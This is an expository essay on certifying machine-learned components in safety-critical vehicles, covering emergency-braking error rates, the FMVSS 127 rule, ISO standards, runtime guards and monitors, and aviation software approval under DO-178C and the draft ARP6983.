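Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, built a minimal automatic emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A trained network detects pedestrians in the camera image, and a controller with fixed logic brakes when a detected pedestrian is within a set safety threshold. Cars on the road usually also have radar and software that tracks each object over time.

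| Link | Task | Source of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | Record images, measure distance and closing speed | Written specification |
| Detection | Find vehicles and pedestrians in the images | Learned from labelled examples |
| Tracking | Match detections from frame to frame and estimate each object's path | Usually written formulas |
| Braking decision | Compare the time to collision with a limit | Written rule with tuned limits |
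| Service brake | Turn the command into braking force | Written specification |

The time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) that can brake at 9 m/s² needs 27.8²/(2 × 9) ≈ 43 metres to stop. If it is approaching a stationary lorry, it must start braking while the time to collision is at least 1.5 seconds. Engineers can check this rule for every distance and speed, but it only helps if the detector has found the lorry.

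The brakes themselves rarely limit the system. Nearly all the cars tested under FMVSS 135, the US brake standard, stopped much better than required, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

### Missed pedestrians and false braking

A detector gives each possible object a score, say from 0 to 1, and engineers choose the threshold above which the system treats the object as real. Suppose that with a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses a real pedestrian in 5% of frames and reports an imaginary one in 0.1%. A threshold of 0.9 might reduce the false reports to 0.01% of frames but raise the misses to 20%. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some real pedestrians score lower than some shadows.

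A camera that takes 30 frames a second takes N = 108,000 an hour. At the lower threshold, the false-alarm rate of p = 0.001 per frame gives 108 false detections an hour, so the system can't brake on the strength of a single frame. Designers can require the object to appear in k frames in a row. Let q be the chance that another false detection follows a false one in the next frame. Each of the Np false frames ends its run with probability 1 − q, so there are Np(1 − q) runs an hour, and a run reaches k frames with probability q^(k−1). The number of false brakings per hour is therefore

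F = N × p × (1 − q) × q^(k−1).

If errors in successive frames are independent, q equals p and F is close to N × p^k.

| Detections required in a row | False brakings per hour, independent errors | False brakings per hour, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 4.2 |

If errors were independent between frames, requiring a detection in five consecutive frames before braking would bring the rate of false braking well below the 10⁻⁸ per hour that standards set for the most critical hardware. If a false detection has a 90% chance of repeating in the next frame, the same rule leaves seven false brakings an hour.

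Errors in successive frames are not independent, because the camera photographs almost the same scene a thirtieth of a second later and the same network processes it. If the shadow of a bridge looks like an obstacle in one frame, it will probably look like one in the next. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained of braking triggered by overpass shadows and by guardrails on curves. Misses repeat for the same reason. In simulations by Bennaceur and colleagues, the car failed to brake for some children, who look small in the image, and for some pedestrians in bad weather, and neither condition changes between frames.

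Waiting for more frames also delays braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, simulated a US test in which a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, and calculated that in one version the car must respond within 0.35 seconds. Ten consecutive frames take 0.3 seconds from first to last, which leaves only 0.05 seconds for the brakes to build up force.

Radar can help more than extra camera frames because its errors often have different causes. A shadow that fools the camera, for instance, doesn't reflect radio waves. If radar wrongly confirmed only one in 1,000 of the camera's false runs, seven false brakings an hour would become seven in 1,000 hours. But a metal guardrail on a curve could mislead both sensors, much as one broken housing can disable two brake circuits. And if both sensors must agree, the car won't brake when either one misses an obstacle.

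### Hyundai's recall over early braking

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 cars and pickups from the 2025 and 2026 model years because they could brake earlier than the driver expected. The company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, attributes this to camera software that Hyundai had "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes. Hyundai had received 376 reports in 18 months, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking*. Four of them involved another car hitting the Hyundai from behind, and the reports alleged four injuries.

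If these vehicles had been on the road for nine months on average and their owners drove an hour a day, they covered about 115 million hours. That is roughly one report per 300,000 hours, far better than the detector in the worked example. But many drivers won't have reported an event, and even the reported rate, about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, is some 300 times the highest rate of dangerous failure allowed at SIL 4, although most of the reported events did no harm.

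Hyundai opened an investigation in January 2025 and reproduced the fault on a test track that June, according to Auto123's *Hyundai recalls 421,000 Vehicles in U.S. over braking issue*. It then tested new software in South Korea, retuned to brake closer to when drivers expect. Hyundai's dealer bulletin, *Front View Camera Forward Collision Avoidance (FCA) Logic Improvement (Recall 302)*, allows 0.3 hours of labour for the update.

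As with the Prius, engineers traced drivers' complaints to a cause they could describe and change. But Hyundai's description points to adjustable limits in the software's logic, so the recall is weak evidence about repairing a trained network. It also shows how reducing one of the two errors can increase the other, since braking later reduces unwelcome stops but may leave less distance in a real emergency. An assessor would want results from the same collision tests before and after the update, and the complaint rate among updated cars.

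Hyundai estimates that about 1% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, according to The Brake Report. This figure is strange because thousands of identical cars share the faulty software, but Hyundai may have been estimating how many would brake early in practice. *Forward collision avoidance system may activate brakes unexpectedly* (2026), a recall-tracking page, lists a completion rate of 29%, so many owners may still have the old software.

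Other manufacturers have had similar complaints. NHTSA began investigating Honda's system in March 2024 and later upgraded the inquiry, which covered about 295,000 cars, 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries.

### The US standard for emergency braking

Congress ordered a minimum standard for AEB in 2021, and NHTSA issued one, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. It covers new cars and light trucks.

| Requirement | Vehicle ahead | Pedestrian |
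|---|---|---|
| System must operate between | 10 and 145 km/h | 10 and 73 km/h |
| Track tests | No contact, at speeds up to 100 km/h | No contact, in daylight and darkness |

In the vehicle tests, the car approaches a target that is stopped, moving slowly or braking. When the target brakes, both may start at 80 km/h with a gap of 12 to 40 metres. The system must also warn the driver of a collision and of its own malfunctions, including a blocked sensor. Two further tests check whether the car brakes falsely when it drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked cars.

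FMVSS 135 lets a test driver repeat some stops, because drivers usually need three or four attempts to achieve the brakes' best performance. FMVSS 127 requires the car to avoid contact on every run. Carmakers asked for a pass mark such as five runs out of seven, arguing that road temperature, dust and cloud cover all affect the result. NHTSA refused because no person presses the pedal in these tests, and a robot does it when a test includes manual braking.

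This is an unusually strict rule for a learned component. A car that avoided contact in 99% of runs would have only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without contact. But a single clean run is weak evidence, because it rules out, with 95% confidence, only a car that fails more than 95% of the time. Brake engineers can also measure their margin directly, since a car that stops in 55 metres is 15 metres inside the limit. Engineers testing a detector have to judge the margin by how early and how steadily it finds the target. The target is a mannequin, and NHTSA accepts that a system may perform differently with real people.

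Carmakers also wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this change would cause one more death and 2,192 more minor injuries a year in pedestrian crashes, and it kept the ban on contact.

Carmakers and NHTSA disagreed most sharply about false braking. Carmakers argued that avoiding every collision at high speed means braking earlier, when a collision is less certain. NHTSA called this speculative because nobody had supplied data showing an increase in false braking. It assumed in its own analysis that the rate would stay the same, and it planned to deal with serious cases through investigations and recalls. It also expected well-designed systems to combine sensors and keep updating their estimates.

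Both arguments have some merit. With a given detector, lowering the threshold to reduce misses increases false alarms, as in the worked example. A better detector can reduce both, and the regulators wanted to make carmakers develop one. They had some reason for optimism. In a test where cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h, the share that avoided it on every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. In the agency's own 2023 tests, the best car collided with the target in only three scenarios, all with a braking vehicle ahead, and at about 5 km/h or less.

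By late 2026 NHTSA had become less confident. On 24 November its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency is now asking for data on false braking, though two years earlier it had found the carmakers' case on that subject speculative.

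The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposed extension. The carmakers' trade group sued to overturn the rule in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold a month later (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension an "unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

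### Where ISO 26262 does not fit a trained detector

FMVSS 127 specifies tests for the finished car, while ISO 26262 covers how engineers develop the car's electronics and software. The first edition of ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, before trained networks were common in cars. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) is an early study of the mismatch between the standard and trained networks. It builds on 2012 work on driver-assistance systems by Spanfelner and colleagues.

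The standard assumes that engineers can fully specify each component and check each stage of the design against the one before. A set of training images can't replace such a specification because the set is always incomplete. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a complete specification for recognising pedestrians, since people learn such categories partly from examples. They suggest partial specifications instead. If a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, for instance, the system can reject anything taller. That removes some false detections but doesn't help the system detect a child the network has missed.

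They also reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software components. About 40% did not apply to a trained model at all. One of these forbids using the same variable name for more than one purpose, a rule that makes programs easier to read but has no meaning for a network's weights. Others would need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers follow a program's steps. Tests that examine only inputs and outputs still work. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged belong to the standard's lower integrity levels, so the gap is widest at the higher levels, which have the strictest requirements. They propose stating what each technique is for, such as making a design clearer, and accepting other ways of achieving it.

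Retraining can also produce a structurally different network, even from the same images, so engineers can't easily reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. The problem is worst in an end-to-end design, where one network turns camera images directly into steering or braking, because retraining can completely change any division of labour inside the network. Salay and colleagues therefore advise using learning only within individual components and connecting them with ordinary software, as in the braking chain described above.

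ISO 26262 also defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. If a detector misses a cyclist because its training data included few cyclists at night, no part has broken and the program has run as written. A driver who stops watching the road because the car seems capable may also crash without any malfunction. Engineers could stretch the definition to cover the missed cyclist, but the driver's inattention falls outside it.

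### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, and harm from misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual load on a lorry, that turn a weakness in the system into a hazard. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They aim to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find more of the unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

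In one such framework, Bennaceur and colleagues write the goal as D, S ⊨ R, meaning that under the assumptions D about the surroundings, a system that behaves according to S must meet the requirements R. A search program varies the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction until the simulated car breaks a requirement. Engineers can then change the system, make the requirement more precise, or narrow the assumptions. For failures in extreme fog, Bennaceur and colleagues treat the assumptions as too broad.

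Narrowing the assumptions can be a real repair, as it was when Waymo took its cars off freeways. It is less convincing for AEB, because even if the manufacturer declares that the system doesn't work in fog, people will still drive in it, and some will expect the car to brake. The search also finds only failures that involve the features engineers thought to vary, and the paper does not claim that it finds them all.

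ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies specifically to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive the learned component's requirements from the vehicle's, manage training and test data as carefully as other engineering work, build an argument that the component is safe enough, and keep monitoring it on the road. An assessor can examine this work instead of requirements traced line by line into code.

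Neither document sets an error rate that every pedestrian detector must meet, or a number of images that is always enough. The manufacturer proposes the limits and has to justify them. If it chooses a limit of one false braking in 100,000 hours, then by the calculation used earlier for brakes, it needs 300,000 hours of driving without one. A fleet of 100 test cars driving eight hours a day would cover that in about a year. Misses are much harder to measure this way, because a test car may drive for months without an imminent collision. The manufacturer has to rely on staged tests and simulation, and argue that they resemble the emergencies its customers will meet. If it retrains the detector, it must also argue that the hours driven with the earlier version are still valid evidence.

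### Crash reductions and the driver's role

Emergency braking prevents many crashes despite these weaknesses. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with NHTSA, reported in 2025 that AEB had reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% for 2021 to 2023. The same study found a smaller reduction, 9%, in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2022 that cars with AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but she found no reduction at night on unlit roads. These studies compare cars with and without the system rather than assigning it at random, so differences between drivers may account for some of the effect.

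Even the recalled Hyundais probably prevented far more crashes than their early braking caused. According to NHTSA, the United States had about 1.75 million rear-end crashes a year from 2016 to 2019. Americans drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, which at an average of 30 mph is about 107 billion hours. At that rate, 115 million hours of driving would produce around 1,900 rear-end crashes, and a system that prevented half would have prevented more than 900. Hyundai knew of four crashes linked to early braking. The true number is probably higher, and the estimate assumes these cars match the average in the studies, but correcting for either is unlikely to make up the difference.

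Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can be useful even if it works in only half of emergencies, because the driver is still responsible for braking. A service brake that unreliable would be illegal. When the AEB detector misses a stopped car, an attentive driver stops anyway, and an inattentive one is usually no worse off than in a car without the system. Under ISO 26262, a failure to brake automatically therefore gets a lower integrity level than the loss of the service brake. False braking can warrant a higher level than a miss, because the driver behind may have no time to react. The US standard instead emphasizes misses, with many tests for them and only two for false braking.

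An assessor could accept the crash figures as good evidence that AEB should be in cars and still reject them as evidence that its detector could replace the driver. Someone arguing for certifying learned perception could reasonably cite the figures, since they come from millions of ordinary drivers, measure harm directly, and improved as the technology did. But they describe the driver and detector together, so nobody can work out the detector's own failure rate from them. They also depend on how drivers respond to the help. If drivers pay less attention because they trust the car to brake, more of the detector's misses will become crashes, even though the network has not changed.

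The same miss has different consequences in a driverless car, where no one in the vehicle is watching the road. Perez quotes the safety campaigners, who complain that the US transport department is delaying the braking standard while speeding up the rollout of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking. Developers of driverless cars can use better sensors and more computing power than an ordinary car has, but they need evidence that the automated system is safe on its own, because they can't count on a driver to catch half of its mistakes.

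## Conventional guards around learned components

With automatic emergency braking, the driver remains responsible for stopping the car. In a system without a driver, engineers can let a learned component perform the main task and assign the safety function to a guard, a simpler component that can override the learned one. An assessor then has to certify only the guard, which can be ordinary software with a written specification.

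Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this design in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They hold that engineers must understand almost completely how a critical component works, which they consider infeasible for a trained network. They therefore try to make safety depend on such networks as little as possible. The opposite approach is to gather enough evidence about the network itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both approaches and expect most real systems to fall between them.

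### How a guard takes over

Bloomfield and Rushby's simplest example is an unmanned aircraft that is considered safe as long as it stays inside a defined block of airspace, called a geofence. The arrangement has four parts.

| Part | Task | In the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Does the useful work | A trained network flies the route |
| Monitor | Checks whether the system is within safe limits | Ordinary software compares the aircraft's position with a stored boundary |
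| Fallback | Keeps the system safe without the primary | A conventional autopilot turns the aircraft back |
| Switching rule | Determines when the fallback takes over and when the primary may resume | The autopilot takes over when the boundary is closer than the distance needed to turn |

The fallback must take over while it can still succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the aircraft flies straight at the boundary at 25 m/s and can bank at 30 degrees. Its turning radius is

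r = v² / (g × tan 30°) = 25² / (9.8 × 0.577) ≈ 110 metres.

After a quarter turn the aircraft is flying parallel to the boundary, 110 metres closer to it than when the turn began. A one-second delay adds 25 metres, and engineers might allow another 10 for navigation error. A tailwind of 10 m/s would push the aircraft about 80 metres further during the eight seconds that the delay and turn take. The guard must therefore take over at least 225 metres from the boundary.

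Engineers can measure or limit every quantity in this rule, and none depends on how the network was trained. The monitor also has to check speed and attitude, since the network could otherwise put the aircraft into a dive the autopilot couldn't recover from. With those checks, the guard provides a kind of worst-case guarantee that nobody has for KataGo. As long as the guard's own navigation and controls work, developers could retrain the network every week without arguing again that the aircraft will stay inside its airspace. The guarantee covers only the hazard of leaving that airspace, so the aircraft could still hit another one inside it.

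Waymo's freeway restriction works similarly, because a map is enough to enforce it. Designers can also change the task so that a simple guard is sufficient. For instance, a driverless shuttle on its own track does not need elaborate perception to avoid other traffic.

### Why ordinary software is easier to certify

A guard made of conventional software can still contain mistakes, as the Prius brakes did. Its advantage is that an assessor can combine its operating record with a review of its design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system known only to have run for n hours without failing has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. If a design review also gives 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, the assessor can expect about 10n more hours without failure.

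They then propose making the claim in stages. The few copies in service during the first year might run for 100,000 hours in total, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. That year's experience would support a larger claim about the next. A trained network may not qualify for this shortcut, because nobody can review its weights and conclude that it probably has no faults. The shortcut also depends on justifying the 95% figure, which requires judging the quality of the engineering.

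### Why a guard that needs learned perception is harder to certify

A guard for a car has to locate other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby divide a driving system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses the model to plan and steer. Conventional software can check the action part and reject, for example, a lane change that would hit a car in the next lane. But if perception has missed that car, the model doesn't contain it and the software will allow the lane change.

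Perception systems usually lack the written requirements and hazard analysis that traditional certification depends on. Several research groups propose choosing training data that covers each identified hazard, but training needs so much data that other AI systems often label it, which makes the data's quality uncertain. Researchers can prove that similar images get the same answer only for fairly simple networks, and such a proof would not show that the answer is right. The National Academies describe verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models.

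Adding sensors doesn't necessarily help. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, switched between "vehicle" and "other", then gave "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never correctly predicted her path. Developers now have better ways to combine sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to provide assurance for these methods.

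How much this matters depends on the failure rate society will accept. Bloomfield and Rushby think driverless cars must be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, because the public will tolerate few deaths caused by machines. They quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 such deaths a year in Germany, a tenth of current road deaths, would be a disaster. By the earlier Waymo calculation, a fleet would need about 27 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate was a hundredth of the US average. If the public accepted cars that were only somewhat safer than human drivers, a few hundred million miles might be enough, and the case against relying on learned perception would be much weaker.

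### Diversity, defence in depth and small operating domains

Bloomfield and Rushby compare several ways of building a guard for a system that needs perception.

| Arrangement | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and action, no guard | Not assured |
| Conventional guard with its own simple sensing | Assured, but it may intervene crudely or too often |
| Guard that checks actions against the primary's model | Not assured, because errors in the model affect both |
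| Guard with a separate learned perception system | Not assured, because the guard's model may be the wrong one |
| Two different perception systems contributing to one model, plus a guard on actions | Weakly assured |
| The same, with a conventional emergency guard behind it | Assured, and the emergency guard should have to act less often |

The emergency guard might be a radar that triggers the brakes, which is simpler than the camera-based systems described earlier. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider it feasible to provide strong assurance for such a guard in a narrow operating domain, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph.

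Defence in depth means putting several layers of protection between a fault and an accident. Nuclear plants have an operating system that runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system that brings the plant back when it approaches unsafe conditions, and a shutdown system that the safety argument relies on. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, so the limitation system is useful for avoiding them, even though the safety argument does not rely on it.

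A car could have a similar middle layer. Suppose the primary system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A radar guard would detect an obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. A second learned system, trained separately and designed to be more cautious, could change lanes earlier. Its developers would only have to show that it makes emergency braking tolerably rare, which is much easier than showing that it prevents every collision.

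The middle layer is also an example of diversity, the use of components that differ in design, sensors or training data so that they are less likely to fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable. But they give diversity only limited weight because, they say, engineers struggle to show how much it helps in any particular case.

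Bloomfield and Rushby would also divide the operating domain into small parts, each with its own guard. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while highway driving might need a camera that looks further ahead and a guard that reduces speed. A selector would choose the guard for the current conditions, and it might have to use machine learning. They think choosing a guard is simple enough to be manageable, but the National Academies warn that a detector that relies on learned vision to tell whether a car is in its operating domain will also make mistakes. A selector could probably use a map to tell a highway from a city street, but Waymo's difficulties with flooded roads suggest that weather is harder to recognize.

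### What the National Academies advised in 2025

The National Academies' committee suggests that engineers design for errors in perception by adding mechanisms to detect faults, and radar and lidar for situations in which camera-based recognition fails. The committee published findings and a research agenda rather than formal recommendations.

Committee member Dietterich called for redundancy and guardrails that detect a likely mistake and "switch to a more reliable backup strategy", as Frueh (2025) reports in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. Committee chair George Pappas said such safeguards are needed whenever machine learning is used in a safety-critical setting.

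The committee puts more faith in improving the learned component than Bloomfield and Rushby do. It wants each component to report its uncertainty so that the system can respond. For example, if a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and move closer until it can. The committee also wants systems to detect unfamiliar objects. Engineers would then collect new data, retrain the component and test it again.

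These signals would make useful triggers for a guard, but they can fail in the same way as the component they describe. The committee explains that a network learns to represent only the features that mattered in training. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the network may represent it as something familiar and raise no alarm. Engineers can test the detector on unfamiliar objects held back from training, but they cannot check before deployment that these resemble the objects the system will encounter.

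### When failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose that a primary controller fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and that in tests its guard misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. If the guard's misses are independent of the primary's failures, the rate for the whole system is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is the limit for SIL 3. The correct formula, though, is

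system failure rate = λ × m,

where λ is the primary's failure rate and m is the share of the primary's failures that the guard misses. That share may be very different from the guard's miss rate in general tests.

For example, suppose one dangerous situation in 500 is hard to perceive, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes crossing in heavy rain. The guard misses 30% of these and 0.04% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.002 × 0.3 + 0.998 × 0.0004, which is still about one in 1,000. But if the primary fails only in the hard situations, m is 30% and the system fails 3 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is 300 times the first answer and too high even for SIL 1.

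Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the 10⁻⁴ failure probabilities of two diverse systems and claim 10⁻⁸. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so both could fail at once. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set included such an event. They add that such rare cases don't seem to run out as developers collect more.

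Measuring m directly takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses no more than one in 1,000 of the primary's failures, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 of those failures without a miss. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours, as long as demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the whole system. Simulation can produce failures much faster, but the result is reliable only to the extent that the simulated failures match real ones.

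### How further training changes a monitor's usefulness

Even a well-measured m may not hold after retraining. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). They trained one network to do all the driving and saved five versions during training. Their monitor had no learned parts. It used lidar, a different sensor from the network's, to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and it triggered emergency braking when the car got too close.

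The researchers set up 2,400 trips by combining 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each version of the network drove every trip without the monitor until the car arrived or crashed. The researchers then replayed each trip that ended in a crash, using the same driving actions but with the monitor able to brake. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented is its coverage, which equals 1 − m.

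The table averages their results over the four traffic levels.

| Version of the network | Crashes per km, alone | Coverage of the monitor | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.174 |

The monitor made every version safer. Version 5 crashed 31% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 13% more often when both had it. The contrast was greatest when the researchers doubled the number of other vehicles. Version 5 then had 26% fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. Assuming that the monitor's coverage measured with version 2 still applied to version 5 would have led to a prediction of 0.107 crashes per km, which is 39% too low.

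The network and monitor did not share a sensor or training data, so a common blind spot probably does not explain the result. Further training mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. It must also have made some other crashes more frequent, because the rate of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent went up.

Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, but say it does not show how common that is in real cars. Without a monitor, their best network still crashed about once every 2.4 km. They tested only one monitor, and with it, versions 2 and 5 had almost the same crash rate in the lightest traffic (0.120 and 0.125 crashes per km). A mature system might behave differently, but its developers could not assume that it would.

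The effect can also cancel an improvement exactly. Suppose a primary controller fails 1,000 times in ten million hours and the guard misses one of those failures. Retraining removes 900 failures, all of which the guard would have caught. The primary now fails a tenth as often, but the guard misses one in 100 of its failures instead of one in 1,000. The system still has one accident in ten million hours, so it is no safer.

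Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller. This makes a guard much less useful if engineers know only its average performance. The geofence avoids this problem because its switching rule works for any route the network might fly. For other guards, engineers could replace the average miss rate with the rate for the worst kind of hazard. In the earlier example that rate is 30%, which gives a poor system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. That figure would remain valid after retraining, provided the primary failed no more often than before and the engineers had identified every kind of hazard.

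### Objections to guards

Critics of simple guards worry most about needless interventions. In the CARLA experiments, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps in which no crash was coming. At ten steps a second, a rate of 0.5% means 180 false alarms an hour, though many would have come in quick succession. The experiments didn't include the consequences of false alarms, such as a car behind running into one that brakes for no reason. A middle layer can reduce the number of justified emergency stops, but it doesn't prevent the emergency guard from reacting to something harmless. Engineers can make the guard less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers.

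A guard against forward collisions also leaves many hazards uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an analysis that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. A few well-tested responses might cover most of these categories, because a guard need not identify how a crash came about, and in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. But San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services without hitting anything. Braking or swerving doesn't help when a taxi blocks a fire engine, because stopping causes the harm.

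In some tasks no fallback is obviously safe. A car can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Even a nuclear shutdown can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment. Engineers can sometimes solve this by restricting the operating domain so that a safe option is always available, such as by keeping an aircraft within gliding distance of a landing site. If the fallback has to do nearly everything the primary system does, it will probably need learned perception too, and certifying it will be just as hard.

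A guard may still fail to detect the same things as the primary. Separate sensors and training data help, but nobody can show that they remove the problem. Where possible, it is better to give the guard information that doesn't require interpreting a scene. If school buses transmitted their position and the state of their stop arms by radio, a few lines of conventional software could keep a driverless car stopped, even after a remote assistant had wrongly told it to proceed. This would require a working transmitter on every bus, and it wouldn't help the guard detect pedestrians, who don't carry transmitters.

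## Certification rules for learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities must approve any airborne software that affects safety, even if a guard can override it. They mainly examine how the software was developed. Since 2019 a joint committee of European and American engineers has been writing rules that would let a trained network qualify in a similar way. Its draft covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service, in functions whose failure is unlikely to kill anyone.

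### How authorities approve software today

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. Before applying it, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or malfunctioned. The worst credible effect determines the development assurance level (DAL), aviation's counterpart to the integrity levels used for cars.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Code that tests must exercise |
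|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Every statement and decision outcome, with each condition shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Every statement and decision outcome |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | 10⁻³ | No set share |

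As with cars, the hourly limits apply to hardware. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid giving software a failure probability and instead require a more rigorous development process at higher levels.

That process links each requirement to the code. Engineers turn what the system must do into high-level software requirements, refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At the higher levels, an assessor can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to the lines that implement it.

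Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If some code never ran, the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing, or the program contains code nobody asked for, which can cause unintended behaviour.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The program that runs a trained network could pass much of this review. For a small network like those built for ACAS Xu, the program needs little more than a few dozen lines of code that read the weights, multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. Engineers can trace those lines to a design that lists the layers and the value of every weight.

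Traceability fails one step earlier, between the high-level requirements and that list of weights. A requirement might be to detect a runway sign from 85 metres, but no engineer chose any particular weight to achieve this. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by their joint committee to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), identifies the same gap. Training produces the low-level design, and engineers can't trace that design directly to what the function needs.

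Structural coverage also stops being informative. In the 2025 paper *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that every input exercises all of a network's nodes to some degree. One test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. In the small program described above, the main decision is whether a number is negative, and a single input will usually produce both positive and negative numbers. That input would cover the code without showing how the network responds to any other input.

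### The draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many aviation standards, set up the committee in 2019. In 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, in which it concluded that existing methods alone could not provide enough confidence in learned components. Its draft standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, leaves DO-178C in place and adds rules for the model.

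The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For a sign detector, this would include the steps that prepare each camera image and the rule for deciding whether enough images contain the sign. Engineers still do the usual hazard assessment for the aircraft and derive the constituent's requirements from it.

They also define the model's operating domain, which has to be more detailed than a description of where the aircraft may fly. For a sign detector, it might cover distance, viewing angle, glare, rain and dirt on the lens. Pai stresses that engineers must also describe how often different inputs occur, because a model's average error rate depends on those frequencies. The rest of the system must keep inputs from outside the domain away from the model.

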